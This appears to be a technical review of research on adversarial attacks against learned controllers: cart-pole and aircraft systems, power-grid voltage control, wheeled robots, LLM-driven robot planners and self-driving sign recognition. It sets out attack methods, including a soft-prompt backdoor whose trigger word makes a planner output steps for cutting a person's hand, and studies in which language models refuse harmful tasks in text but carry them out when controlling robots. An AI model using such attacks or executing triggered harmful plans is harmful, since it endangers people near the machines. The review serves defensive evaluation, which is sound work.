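An attack that only aims to reduce reward can still make a system unsafe when low reward and unsafe behaviour usually occur together. Jiang and colleagues showed this with a controller balancing a pole on a moving cart, where losing reward usually also means letting the pole fall. With changes of up to 0.03, a learned attack that only reduced reward made every run fail, while their own attack left 54 per cent of runs safe. With changes of up to 0.02, neither attack caused any failures.

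### Searching for the smallest dangerous disturbance

A failed attack doesn't prove that a controller is safe, because a better attacker might succeed. For some controllers, researchers can use a slower search to find the smallest disturbance that makes the controller unsafe from a given starting state, and to prove that no smaller one would make it unsafe.

The search relies on a neural network verifier, a program that can prove whether any change up to a given size would make a network choose a particular action. If such a change exists, the verifier also gives an example of it. The search then builds a tree of the states that the system could reach:

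1. For each possible action in the current state, it calls the verifier repeatedly to find the smallest change to the observation that would trigger that action. The action that the controller would take anyway needs no change.
2. A simulator works out where each action leads, and these new states become branches of the tree.
3. The search gives each branch a noise level, which is the largest change needed at any step along it, and always extends the branch with the lowest level.
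4. It stops when a branch reaches an unsafe state.

Suppose two routes lead to a collision. The first needs changes of 0.2 and then 0.9 per cent of the sensor's range, so its noise level is 0.9, its largest change. The second needs changes of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4 per cent, so its level is 0.5. The search starts along the first route because its opening change is smaller. Since the next change on that route is 0.9, the search switches to the second route and follows it to the collision. It would have found any route with a level below 0.5 earlier, so 0.5 is the minimum.

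Gradient attacks, including Liu and colleagues' quick search, only follow the direction that seems most harmful, so they can stop at a disturbance far larger than necessary or find none. The exact search covers every route up to a maximum length. Even if engineers stop it early, they learn that, from that starting state, the system is safe against all disturbances below the level the search has reached.

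The researchers tried the search on an aircraft collision-avoidance network, a formation-flying aircraft, a simulated Moon lander and a pole on a cart. For collision avoidance, noise of 0.63 per cent of each variable's range, or about 2.3 degrees for an angle, was enough to cause a collision from the most vulnerable starting position. Their summary gives the noise needed in all four systems as under 1 per cent, but their detailed results give a minimum of 7.1 per cent for formation flying.

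Every dangerous route needed disturbances at more than one moment. Most routes required the attacker to alter more than three quarters of the observations in the two aircraft systems, and fewer than half in the pole and lander systems. These results support the view that small errors usually have to persist before a machine becomes unsafe.

The researchers also used the pole to measure how much the faster attacks miss. In 50 trials where noise of 1.6 per cent was enough to make the system fail, two gradient-based attacks first succeeded at 13.2 and 14.7 per cent. A learned attacker did much better, first succeeding at 1.65 per cent, but it needed 2.5 per cent to succeed every time. Engineers who tested the controller only with the gradient attacks and 10 per cent noise would have found no failures.

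The proof applies only when the controller chooses from a short list of actions and the number of routes is small enough to search. For the pole, the researchers looked only 15 steps ahead. To compare many starting positions, they used a sampling method that picks promising ones. For collision avoidance, it found a minimum of 0.65 per cent, slightly above the true minimum of 0.63 per cent.

The results may not carry over to a similar controller either. When the researchers applied the disturbances for formation flying to a version with continuous steering and throttle, the aircraft came closer together but never collided.

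### Voltage control in power grids

In robot simulations, the safety limit is often a line or circle chosen for the test, but power grids have established limits. Voltages usually have to stay within about 5 per cent of their nominal value. In an early study, *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021) showed that altering grid measurements by at most 5 per cent could mislead learned controllers into unsafe operation. The same kind of attack did much less damage to a conventional controller that plans ahead with a model of the grid.

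*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, 2026) studied a larger simulated network with 123 connection points (buses) and 20 solar power systems. A learned controller set batteries, transformers and other equipment once an hour. The attacker could alter every voltage reading by up to 0.1 and had full access to the controller.

The simulations used two attacks. The single-step attack computes a harmful direction once and moves most readings as far as the budget allows. The repeated attack takes 20 smaller steps and recalculates the direction after each. The table covers 50 simulated days, or 1,200 hourly decisions, and counts a violation for each bus outside the voltage limits.

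| Controller | Attack | Violations | Average reward per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 650 | −7.11 |
| Ordinary training | Single-step | 3,000 | −23.34 |
| Ordinary training | Repeated | 5,437 | −19.96 |
| Trained on single-step attack | Single-step | 0 | −9.43 |
| Trained on single-step attack | Repeated | 257 | −10.35 |
| Trained on repeated attack | Single-step | 0 | −9.16 |
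| Trained on repeated attack | Repeated | 0 | −8.49 |

The repeated attack caused almost twice as many violations as the single-step attack but reduced the reward less. Ranking the two by lost reward would therefore have wrongly identified the single-step attack as more dangerous. The reward combines voltage errors with energy losses and the cost of switching equipment, so it can fall without more voltages leaving the safe range.

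Adversarial training also didn't reduce the controller's reward here. Without an attack, the controller trained on the repeated attack received a reward of −6.73 a day, slightly better than the original controller's −7.11. Liu and colleagues' robots lost a lot of reward because they had to give up speed or distance for safety. In Chung and Zhang's task, keeping voltages steady is part of the reward, so training for safety also improves the reward.

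The original controller also performed poorly without any interference. It caused 650 violations, about one every two hours, so it is not an example of a controller that failed only under attack. Chung and Zhang suggest that part of the benefit of adversarial training may have come simply from more varied practice.

The attacker is also allowed to make large changes to the readings. If the controller receives voltages in the usual units, where 1 is nominal, a change of 0.1 is twice the distance from nominal to the safety limit. The attacker could make a normal voltage look dangerously low, and a controller that responded sensibly to the false reading would push the real voltage too high. A more robust network can ignore some of these changes, but it can't recover information that the attacker has removed from every reading.

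### Observations that look plausible

A perturbation budget is a rough measure of how noticeable a change is. A change of 0.1 may be obvious if it makes a voltage jump, but invisible if the voltage was already varying. Recent attacks are therefore designed to produce false observations that resemble those the controller would normally receive.

*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* presents an attack on controllers that use images. The attacker trains an image generator on ordinary recordings to predict the next image from the last few. During the attack, a second calculation steers the generator towards images that make the controller choose a bad action. A detector trained on real images keeps them realistic.

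In a driving simulator, one version of the attack removed pedestrians and bicycles from the car's view of a crossing but left the rest of the street unchanged. Another showed the car a consistent but imaginary journey in which it had already passed the crossing. When the attacker could choose harmful pictures at every step, the average reward fell from 40.3 to 9.8 under the first attack and 6.2 under the second. None of the five defences tested against the imaginary journey did better than the undefended controller.

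Some of those defences clean up altered images before the policy sees them, which works well against faint noise. In a road-crossing game, a conventional attack that changed each pixel by up to 15 on a scale of 0 to 255 altered only 3.2 per cent of a defended controller's actions, while the imaginary journey altered 51.4 per cent. The cleaning program cannot remove the false picture as noise because it looks like a normal scene.

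These changes are small only in how suspicious they look, with no limit on how much each pixel changes, and they can still be noticed. A pedestrian who disappears from one picture to the next doesn't fit the earlier pictures. An imaginary journey fits them but moves further and further from reality, so a single genuine picture could reveal it. The researchers found no attack that changed the meaning of the scene, matched the earlier pictures and stayed close to reality.

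The attack also requires the attacker to know the policy and its defences and to see the true scene in real time. The experiments measured lost reward, so the scores do not show how often the simulated car hit someone.

Choosing which readings to alter can also make an attack more efficient. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared two attacks on a four-wheeled robot that had to avoid hazards on the way to a goal. When they spread the disturbance evenly over all its readings, the robot went slightly off course but still arrived. When they applied the same total disturbance mainly to readings from the front, the robot ran into hazards and never reached the goal. This advantage depends on how researchers limit the disturbance. If each reading has its own limit, as in Liu and colleagues' tests, leaving some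 readings unchanged doesn't let the attacker alter the others more.

In medicine, a false reading must fit the patient's other measurements to be plausible. *ROAST* (2026) describes an attacker who breaks into the link between a patient's sensors and the app that recommends insulin doses. The attacker keeps each false reading within the range a human body can produce and preserves its normal relation to other measurements. For example, a false heart rate should still fit the patient's blood pressure. An alarm that checks each reading separately would miss these false readings.

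### What the simulators leave out

Most of these experiments ignore the errors that real sensors make even without an attack. Jiang and colleagues assume that sensor noise is negligible, so their attacker always knows the true state. On a real machine, noise would make it harder for the attacker to calculate the best false reading. But it could also hide the attack, since an alarm has to allow for natural variation in the readings. An experiment without noise can't show which effect is larger.

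Attacks that work in simulation may also be too slow for a real system. A simulator usually pauses while the attacker calculates the next change, but a real car keeps moving. Chen and colleagues' attack needed up to half a second per step. That is fast enough for a grid controller that acts once an hour, but a car that makes 20 decisions a second would make ten in that time. Liu and colleagues' faster attack takes less than 10 milliseconds, but a real attacker would also have to intercept the reading and deliver the false one before the controller acted.

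The attacker may not control every sensor. In the collision-avoidance system, the smallest dangerous noise rose from 0.63 to 1.38 per cent when the attacker could alter only the most sensitive of three inputs. Without access to that input, the attacker needed much more noise.

The simulated machine can also be too simple. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the gap between standard test grids and real ones a significant challenge. A simplified grid may lack equipment that would limit an attack's damage or connections that would spread it.

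Most of these experiments also connect the learned controller directly to the machine. In the insulin system that *Learning from the Good Ones* (2025) describes, by contrast, a detector screens each glucose reading, a neural network predicts future glucose, an app calculates a dose and the patient approves it before the pump delivers it. If an attacker makes low glucose look high, the detector may reject the reading, or the patient may notice symptoms and refuse the dose. If both miss the attack, the harm is hard to reverse because, as *GlucOS* (2024) points out, nobody can remove insulin from the body once the pump has delivered it.

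## Experiments on robots with altered inputs

Physical robots have noisy sensors, delays and imperfect motors, which most simulations leave out. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues tested an attack in simulation and then on a physical robot. They wanted to know whether recordings of safe behaviour are enough to attack a controller whose internal workings are unknown. Liu and colleagues' strongest attacks use the policy and its critics, and Jiang and colleagues' attacker knows the written safety rule. Recordings are easier to get because researchers release them to help others train safe controllers.

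### What an attacker can learn from recordings

The attacker starts with 20 recorded runs of a safe controller. Each run contains observations, the actions that followed and the observations that came next. The recordings don't mark which states are dangerous. The attacker can also practise the same task in a matching environment, such as a copy of the simulator. This environment provides the reward but not the safety cost.

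From this material the attacker builds three models:

1. A danger score. A new controller, the learner, practises the task, and the attacker trains a network to output −1 for states in the recordings and +1 for states that the learner visits. States that the learner enters but the recorded controller avoids get a high score.
2. A substitute policy. The learner practises again with the danger score as a penalty, which pushes it towards the recorded behaviour. The final version stands in for the unknown policy.
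3. A prediction model. It estimates the next observation from the current one and an action, using only the recordings.

Suppose the delivery car always stays at least 2 metres behind other vehicles in its recordings. A learner trained to arrive early closes the gap to half a metre, so the danger score rises as the gap shrinks, even though the attacker never knew of a rule about following distance. The score can also be wrong. For example, if the recorded car happened to avoid a harmless street, that street would look dangerous too.

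At each step of the attack, the attacker looks for the change δ, within the budget ε, that maximises

ĉ(f(o, π(o + δ))).

Here o is the true observation, π the substitute policy, f the prediction model and ĉ the danger score. Only the policy receives the altered observation; the prediction model receives the true one, because a false reading changes what the car does next but not where it is now. After 25 small adjustments, the attacker sends the altered observation to the real controller. The attack works to the extent that the real policy reacts to this observation as the substitute did.

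### Results in simulation

Fan and colleagues attacked four of the car and drone controllers that Liu and colleagues released, in runs of up to 300 steps. The table shows the average number of steps per run that broke the safety rule when the attacker could change each input value by up to 0.10. In the last column, the attacker still uses the learned danger score but has the real policy instead of a substitute.

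| Task | No attack | Random changes | Recordings only | Real policy known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, circling | 0.7 | 39.1 | 96.8 | 100.7 |
| Car, running | 0.1 | 34.0 | 58.5 | 70.2 |
| Drone, circling | 0.0 | 11.7 | 43.2 | 68.8 |
| Drone, running | 0.0 | 128.8 | 65.6 | 267.1 |

For the circling car, the recordings helped the attacker almost as much as a copy of the policy did. For the running drone, they helped much less, and random changes did about twice as much harm as the attack based on the recordings. The substitute probably reacted differently from the real drone, so the attacker's chosen changes pushed the drone in directions that didn't help the attack.

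Random changes also harm these robots far more than they harmed Wu and colleagues' driving network. The robots receive far fewer numbers than a camera image contains, so random changes cancel out less. If random changes alone make a controller unsafe, the limit on the size of changes is generous to the attacker.

Across all tasks and budgets, the attack did more damage than random changes in 12 of 15 comparisons. In 7 of those, it also did more damage than both of Liu and colleagues' attacks that use the controller's own critics. It was less reliable against a wider set of controllers that Fan and colleagues trained independently, where it did more damage than random changes in 19 of 33 comparisons.

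The fifth task used a driving simulator, MetaDrive. At the largest budget, the average safety cost rose from 0.01 to 11.93, while the reward fell only slightly, from 256.5 to 246.7. The cost counts only steps above 10 kilometres an hour and excludes collisions and road departures. A run can last 1,001 steps, so the car was speeding for a small part of the journey.

The running drone is a less convincing example of reward masking a loss of safety. Fan and colleagues cite it because its reward rose from 829 to 964 as the attacker's budget grew, even though its cost rose from 8.7 to 256.1. But the drone earned 1,137 without an attack, so anyone who knew the normal figure would have seen a drop of at least 15 per cent.

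The safety cost can also mislead, because a crash ends the run and the cost stops accumulating. When the budget rose from 0.01 to 0.20, the share of steps in which the circling drone broke its rule rose from 9 to 26 per cent, but the share of runs that ended early rose from 4 to 94 per cent, so the total cost per run fell. By this measure, a drone that breaks the rule in 26 per cent of steps and crashes after 100 steps (a cost of 26) looks slightly safer than one that breaks it in 9 per cent of steps and survives all 300 (a cost of 27).

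### Recordings of a different controller

Keeping a controller's recordings secret may do little to protect it. Fan and colleagues repeated the attack with recordings of another controller trained for the same task, and the typical damage was about the same (the median ratio was 1.03).

The attack on the running car failed when the attacker used the car's own recordings, because they contained too few violations for the attacker to learn a useful danger score. With recordings of a different car, the attack raised the cost from 4.9 to 102.4 for one controller and from 0 to 129.8 for another. An attacker whose first set of recordings fails can therefore look for another.

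The attacker may not need a very good danger score, because pushing these controllers into unfamiliar states was often dangerous in itself. Fan and colleagues replaced the score with simple measures of how far a state is from anything in the recordings. In three of the tasks, at a budget of 0.10, the attack using the best of these measures did 41 to 65 per cent as much damage as the full attack.

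All of these results still depend on the attacker being able to practise the task in a similar environment. Fan and colleagues did not test what happens when the practice environment behaves differently from the real one, as a home-made simulator of somebody else's factory robot probably would.

### A wheeled robot on an indoor track

The physical trial used a ROSMASTER R2, a small wheeled robot with a camera, on an indoor track. Its policy was trained on the robot itself. A separate network first compresses each camera image into 128 numbers, and the policy turns these and two motion readings, speed and turning rate, into throttle and steering.

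The attacker alters these 130 numbers by up to 0.1 each, which models an intruder inside the robot's perception software. Each run lasted 300 steps unless the robot left the track. The cost in the table is the share of those 300 steps in which the robot went too fast, turned too sharply, or had already left the track.

| Attack | Access to the real controller | Runs that left the track | Average cost |
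|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 of 20 | 9.0% |
| Random changes | None | 0 of 5 | 8.0% |
| Largest change in action | None | 4 of 10 | 34.7% |
| Largest change in action probabilities | None | 6 of 15 | 30.8% |
| Danger score | None | 17 of 19 | 65.2% |
| Highest estimated cost | Its cost critic | 3 of 10 | 22.5% |
| Largest change in action | Its policy | 5 of 5 | 83.9% |
| Danger score | Its policy | 5 of 5 | 81.9% |

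Half of the runs under the new attack lasted 93 steps or fewer. A robot that leaves the track at step 93 has a cost of at least 69 per cent for the distance it did not drive, so the costs mostly reflect how early the robots left the track and are a poor measure of speeding.

When the attacker had access to the real policy, changing the robot's actions as much as possible worked as well as using the danger score, since almost any large steering error on a narrow track has the same result. The score helped when the attacker had only a substitute policy, perhaps because knowing which errors matter makes up for a poor guess about how the robot will react.

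Random changes did not push the robot off the track in any of the first five runs, but five runs are too few to rule out luck. If such changes pushed the robot off 40 per cent of the time, five runs without an exit would still happen about one time in thirteen. Nine further runs with random changes at a larger budget of 0.2 also produced no exits, which makes luck a much less likely explanation. At that budget, the new attack with access to the real policy pushed the robot off in all nine runs, typically within 35 steps.

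The order of the runs is a weakness. Fan and colleagues spread them over four sessions on two days without alternating between attacks, so a draining battery or changing light could have affected one attack more than another. However, they ended each session with a run without an attack, and the robot stayed on the track every time. The new attack also had a higher average cost than the older ones in all four within-session comparisons.

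The trial involved one robot, one policy and one indoor track. It also left out the hardest part of an intrusion. The same workstation ran the policy and the attack, so the attacker did not have to send false numbers from another machine or get them to the controller before the real ones. The researchers changed the compressed numbers directly and did not test attacks on the camera image or the scene in front of it. Changing the numbers gives an attacker more freedom than altering the picture or putting an object beside the track, because the attacker can choose combinations that no real scene would produce.

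The allowed change may not be small for every reading either. If the policy receives the robot's speed in metres per second, a change of 0.1 is more than a quarter of the robot's speed limit of 0.36.

### Which defences helped

Liu and colleagues also released controllers trained with six different defences. Three defences train the controller on observations altered by the reward-maximising attacker, the cost-maximising attacker or random noise. The other three penalise the controller for changing its behaviour when an observation changes slightly, using different versions of the penalty labelled kl, klmc and klmr. The next table gives the average cost under Fan and colleagues' attack, again with a budget of 0.10.

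| Defence | Car, circling | Drone, circling | Drone, running |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Trained on reward-maximising attack | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Trained on cost-maximising attack | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Trained on random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Penalty, kl | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Penalty, klmc | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Penalty, klmr | 31.3 | 13.8 | Excluded |

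The klmc penalty cut the circling car's cost from 96.8 to 0.8. Even when the attacker could use the real policy, the cost rose only to 7.5. Training on altered observations protected the car well against random changes, the easier test, but left about two thirds of the damage from the attack.

Training on altered observations seems to have made the running drone much less safe, but the comparison makes the undefended drone look safer than it is, because the attack happened to work badly on it. With access to the real policy, the attacker had raised the undefended drone's cost to 267, more than any defended drone reached here.

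The penalty lowered the running drone's reward from 1,137 to 553 when there was no attack, and Fan and colleagues excluded one version because that drone earned almost no reward. A controller that does very little can be hard to make unsafe, like Liu and colleagues' ants that hardly moved.

A form of caution that sacrificed less reward worked for the running car, at least against small changes. Some cars trained with a different algorithm drove more slowly and earned 7 to 15 per cent less reward. They had no safety cost under attack with budgets up to 0.10, even when the attacker could use the real policy. At 0.20 their safety cost was between 29 and 68, compared with 257 for the faster car. A car breaks the rule in this task by speeding, so driving slowly gives it room for error.

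The owner of a controller might also try to spoil the recordings before releasing them. Fan and colleagues added noise to the recorded observations or actions, or mixed in runs of a controller that acted at random. For the circling drone, this reduced the attack's damage in 14 of 15 tests, but it also made the recordings much less useful to honest users. A controller trained to imitate the spoiled recordings scored at most 387, down from 740. For the running drone, the spoiled recordings often made the attack several times more harmful.

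### Why the two studies disagree about defences

Liu and colleagues ranked the same defences in nearly the opposite order. In their tests, adversarial training protected the robots best, while the penalty made the circling car less safe under one attack. Fan and colleagues attacked controllers that Liu and colleagues had trained, so different versions of the training code do not explain the disagreement.

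Liu and colleagues trained and tested their cars with input changes of up to 0.05 and their drones with changes of up to 0.025. If both research teams used the same units, the cars in Fan and colleagues' table faced changes twice as large as those they were trained on, and the drones faced changes four times as large. A policy that has learned to withstand small changes may have no protection against larger ones.

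The attacks also differ. Liu and colleagues' attackers used the controller's own critics, and their results for adversarial training show the worst of three attacks. Fan and colleagues' attacker used a substitute for the controller, so a low cost could mean that the controller was robust or that the substitute was a poor match for it. Fan and colleagues also tested only one trained controller for each defence, whereas Liu and colleagues averaged over five. This matters because two controllers with the same training can differ a great deal.

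Fan and colleagues varied some of these conditions separately. They ran their attack on the same defended controllers with budgets of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, and for the circling car with the klmc penalty they compared an attacker who had the real policy with one who had only a substitute. But they report no results for Liu and colleagues' attacks on the defended controllers, so the cause of the disagreement is still unknown. Anyone could investigate it by running both groups' attacks on the released controllers with budgets of 0.025, 0.05 and 0.10. Without that comparison, engineers have no good reason to rely on either ranking for a different machine, and would do better to test their own controller against attacks and budgets not used in its training.

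### Hidden trigger words in robot planners

Some robots take instructions in ordinary language. A large language model turns a request such as "Make coffee" into a list of steps, which the robot carries out. An intruder can tamper with the model's training so that a single word later triggers harmful behaviour.

*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel et al., 2025) demonstrates a backdoor of this kind that leaves the language model unchanged. Many robots can share one model on a central server. Each robot keeps a small set of numbers, called a soft prompt, and sends it with every instruction to adapt the model to that robot's work. The attacker either supplies the data for training the soft prompt or gets into the facility where it is trained. Some of the training examples contain a trigger word followed by a harmful plan.

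Training then minimises the sum of two errors. One measures how far the planner's output is from the correct plan for an ordinary instruction, and the other measures how far it is from the attacker's plan when the trigger is present. With the resulting soft prompt, the planner still produces good plans for ordinary instructions. An owner who inspected the central model would find nothing wrong with it, and an ordinary test would be very unlikely to include a trigger such as "herical", which is not a word in any language the robot's users speak.

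Al Nahian and colleagues used up to 20 triggers at once. Many existing defences look for a single word with an unusually strong link to one bad output, and spreading the backdoor over several words weakens that signal. Hand-picked words did not work well in large numbers, so the attacker first searches for the combinations of word fragments that most easily lead the model to the harmful plan.

In a simulated household, adding "herical" to a kitchen robot's instruction always made its planner produce the steps for cutting a person's hand. The researchers also had a physical robot with an arm carry out harmful plans in a controlled laboratory. This shows that a robot can execute such a plan, but not how often it would succeed in a real kitchen, where a person can move away.

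The attacker needs access during training and again later to get the trigger into an instruction. Someone who can give the robot instructions might order it to do harm without using a trigger. A trigger word is more useful if the model, or a person who reads the instructions, would reject an openly harmful order.

### Whether models refuse dangerous orders

Language models often refuse to explain how to hurt people, but this protects a robot's surroundings only if they also refuse to carry out harmful tasks when they control the robot. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google five dangerous tasks, such as putting a lithium power bank in water or pouring bleach and ammonia into one cup, without altering the models' inputs.

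The models refused 73 per cent of the requests in text. In a simulator, where they received camera images and chose the positions of the robot's grippers, they refused 19 per cent. Six of the models then controlled a real two-armed robot in the same way and refused in 18 per cent of 612 trials. When three of them set the angles of the robot's joints instead, they refused in 41 per cent of 252 trials. One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused every request in text and none on the real robot.

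An intruder would therefore often have no refusal to overcome. The refusals that did occur were fragile, because many depended on how the model interpreted the camera image. One task involved stabbing a baby doll. In 35 of the 69 cases where a model refused before moving, it did so because the doll might have been a real child. Two other models described the doll as a bag and never refused.

*Look Before You Jump In* (2026) reports similar results from simulated household scenes, such as one with a cat in the path of a microwave door. Twelve models acted as robot controllers. Ten recognised more than 87 per cent of the dangerous instructions as risky when asked directly, but only two refused in more than 70 per cent of runs. Harm was most common when the hazard appeared in the image but not in the instruction.

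These findings suggest that an intruder could remove a model's reason to refuse by hiding or blurring the hazard in the camera feed. This is an inference, since neither experiment altered the images.

### Altered images and false touch

A vision-language-action model uses one network to turn camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements, so unlike a planner, it produces no readable plan for a person or program to check. *Phantom Menace* (2025) examines attacks that use lasers, electromagnetic interference or ultrasound to disturb these robots' cameras or microphones. The researchers ran most of the tests in simulation and confirmed the findings with selected experiments on real equipment. They report that adversarial training defended the models without reducing ordinary performance, a better result than Liu and colleagues obtained with their robots.

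An intruder with access to the camera feed can alter the images without using lasers. In *PASA-KV* (2026), researchers digitally inserted a patch into images from a real robot arm's head camera. They trained one patch in advance for use on every task, much as Wu and colleagues used one fixed change for all images.

The arm attempted each job, such as putting a carrot in a bowl, ten times. The trial measured whether the arm completed the job, so the results do not show whether a failed attempt was dangerous. Even without an attack, the arm failed all ten attempts to place an object in a drawer.

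Ordinary faults can also lower a robot's performance. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) tested four models with lost camera frames, covered lenses, changed lighting, moved cameras, reworded instructions and different starting positions. Even the least harmful kind of change lowered each model's score by 0.06 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. A drop in performance is therefore weak evidence of an intruder.

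Touch sensors can also be attacked, and *PhantomTac* (2026) describes how small tags can create false force readings in magnetic ones. In laboratory tests on a robot arm and a humanoid robot, the attack led to abnormal grip forces and damaged objects. Encrypting the link to the controller would not help, because the false data come from the sensor itself. A conventional controller that relies on the reading could squeeze just as hard as a learned one.

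Results on vision-language-action models need careful interpretation because many of these models are still bad at their tasks. In *Look Before You Jump In*, the models almost never refused a dangerous instruction, but they caused little harm because they could rarely carry it out. They caused more harm after further training made them better at the tasks.

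## Tests on whole driving systems and cars on sale

The wheeled robot that Fan and colleagues drove off its track used a single policy to turn compressed camera data into steering. Self-driving cars often use several programs instead. A detector finds objects in each camera image, a tracker follows them from one image to the next, a planner chooses a path and speed, and a controller works the pedals and steering. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* that industry-grade systems mostly used this modular design.

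An attack that makes the detector miss a stop sign succeeds at the component level, but it succeeds at the system level only if the car then breaks a safety rule, for example by driving past the stop line. Shen and colleagues reviewed 53 papers from 2017 onwards, which contained 63 attacks and defences. For 74.6 per cent of these, researchers had tested only the component. Of those involving object detection by camera, the most studied component, 7.4 per cent had a system-level test. In comparable reviews of attacks on drones and speech recognition, the shares with a system-level test were 100 and 94 per cent. One likely reason for the gap is that a self-driving test car can cost $250,000.

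### How a car can absorb a missed detection

A tracker keeps a list of objects and does not delete one just because the detector misses it in a single image. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) list the rules for three trackers in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* The tracker in Baidu's Apollo driving software adds an object after four detections in a row and deletes it after six misses in a row. Another, from a research paper, deletes it only after 40 misses.

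Suppose a car travels at 30 miles an hour and takes 20 images a second. It covers 4 metres in six images and 27 metres in 40. If an attack hides a road sign in 90 per cent of images, and each image is independent, the chance that it hides the sign in all six images is 53 per cent, and in all 40 it is 1.5 per cent. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate by Jia and colleagues that hiding an object from the detector 98 per cent of the time may still not be enough to affect tracking.

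The planner can also tolerate errors, because a car only needs to detect a stop sign before the braking point, the last place where it can still stop in time. At 30 miles an hour with hard braking, that point is about 15 metres before the line. An attack that hides the sign at 40 metres but fails at 20 doesn't change where the car stops.

Shen and colleagues tested three published stop-sign attacks in a simulator, at five speeds from 10 to 30 miles an hour and in nine combinations of weather and light. Two could hide the sign in 50 images in a row at the lowest speed, but never made the car cross the stop line. The third, ShapeShifter, hid the sign in more than 90 per cent of images within 10 metres. It caused violations only at 10 miles an hour, when the car was slow enough for the tracker to drop the sign before the car reached it. At higher speeds, the car had detected the sign from further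 away and the tracker still listed it.

### Stop-sign attacks that never stopped the car from stopping

Wang, Luo and colleagues printed stop signs carrying published attack patterns, put them beside a real road and filmed them at distances from 45 metres down to 4. They then measured how often four detectors recognised each sign at each distance. Finally, they drove a simulated car towards a stop sign at 25, 30 and 35 miles an hour, randomly deleting detections to match the measured recognition rates.

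The most successful attack, RP₂, hid the sign from the YOLO v2 detector in 71.2 per cent of images, averaged over nine distance ranges. None of the five combinations of attack and detector caused a violation. In each case, the tracker picked up the sign before the car reached its braking point. With one of the other attacks, for example, the detector still recognised the sign in 90.4 per cent of images between 15 and 20 metres, just before the braking point for 30 miles an hour.

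The 71.2 per cent figure is also a misleading measure of the attack. YOLO v2 could not recognise an untouched stop sign from more than 20 metres away, and five of the nine ranges lie beyond that distance. The detector's average miss rate for the untouched sign, calculated the same way, was 66.4 per cent, so the attack pattern added less than 5 percentage points. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector recognised the sign with the pattern slightly more often than the untouched sign.

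Stop-sign attacks may still be harmful. Wang, Luo and colleagues later made two changes to the patterns to take the whole car into account.

The first concerns the size of the sign in the image. Earlier attack patterns were trained equally on all sizes. But an object's size in an image is inversely proportional to its distance, so a sign doubles in size as the car drives from 40 metres away to 20, and doubles again from 20 metres to 10. At a steady speed, the first doubling takes twice as long as the second, so most of the car's images show a small sign. The number of images that show the sign at size s is proportional to 1/s², and the new patterns are trained on sizes in that proportion.

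The second change limits practice to distances between the point where the detector can first recognise the sign and the braking point. Any success closer to the sign comes too late to affect whether the car stops.

The table shows the effect of making both changes. The critical range is the stretch of road between those two points. The violation rates are averages over the speeds tested, with ten runs at each speed.

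| Attack and detector | Images missed, all distances | Images missed, critical range | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂, YOLO v2: original | 71.2% | 33.1% | 0% |
| RP₂, YOLO v2: redesigned | 87.8% | 84.6% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v3: original | 53.3% | 33.8% | 0% |
| FTE, YOLO v3: redesigned | 70.4% | 65.6% | 70% |
| FTE, YOLO v5: original | 41.0% | 26.6% | 0% |
| FTE, YOLO v5: redesigned | 62.3% | 57.4% | 63% |

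Together, the two changes raised the violation rate from zero to about 70 per cent, averaged over all six combinations of attack and speed. Either change alone raised it by only 20 to 28 percentage points. The redesigned attack on YOLO v5 hid the sign less often overall than the original attack on YOLO v2, but it caused violations in 63 per cent of runs, while the original caused none. Ranking these two attacks by their average success against the detector would therefore misjudge which caused more violations.

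The attack succeeded more often at higher speeds. The redesigned attack on YOLO v5 caused violations in every run at 35 miles an hour, in 80 per cent at 30, and in 10 per cent at 25, where it also needed an extra adjustment. A slower car can brake later, so the attack has to keep working at close range, where these patterns are least effective.

The result for the original attacks also depends on how hard the car can brake. At 35 miles an hour, a car needs about 20 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and 36 metres if it brakes at 3.4. With the gentler braking, the original attack on YOLO v5 did cause violations, in 20 per cent of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50 per cent with those of Autoware, another driving program. The attack fully hid the sign from the detector at 36 metres, and by the time the detector recognised it, the car was too close to stop. Braking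 could be similarly weak in a heavy lorry or on a wet road.

Attacks that hide people were more dangerous even before any redesign. With a published T-shirt pattern, the simulated car hit the pedestrian wearing it in 47 per cent of runs before the redesign and 82 per cent afterwards.

These experiments assume that the attacker knows the detector's internals. They also delete detections independently. Real misses probably come in clusters, because images taken a twentieth of a second apart are almost the same. Long runs of misses would then be more common than in the simulation, and trackers would lose the sign more often.

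### Four cars on sale

Researchers can inspect the programs in a simulated car, but manufacturers usually keep their software secret. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, borrowed or rented four recent models from popular brands and tested whether stickers could stop the cars from recognising signs. Two of the cars display stop signs to the driver and three display speed limits, which gives five functions to attack. The researchers computed three published attacks on each of two substitute detectors, making 30 combinations of attack, detector and function, and tried each combination three times.

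The cars drove at 5 miles an hour on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons, starting about 50 metres from the sign. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. Without stickers, every car displayed every sign.

Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect in any run. The other two fooled one car's stop-sign display in all three runs. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers, where the tests mostly measured how well the attacks transferred from one research model to another.

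| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Successful combinations in the four cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

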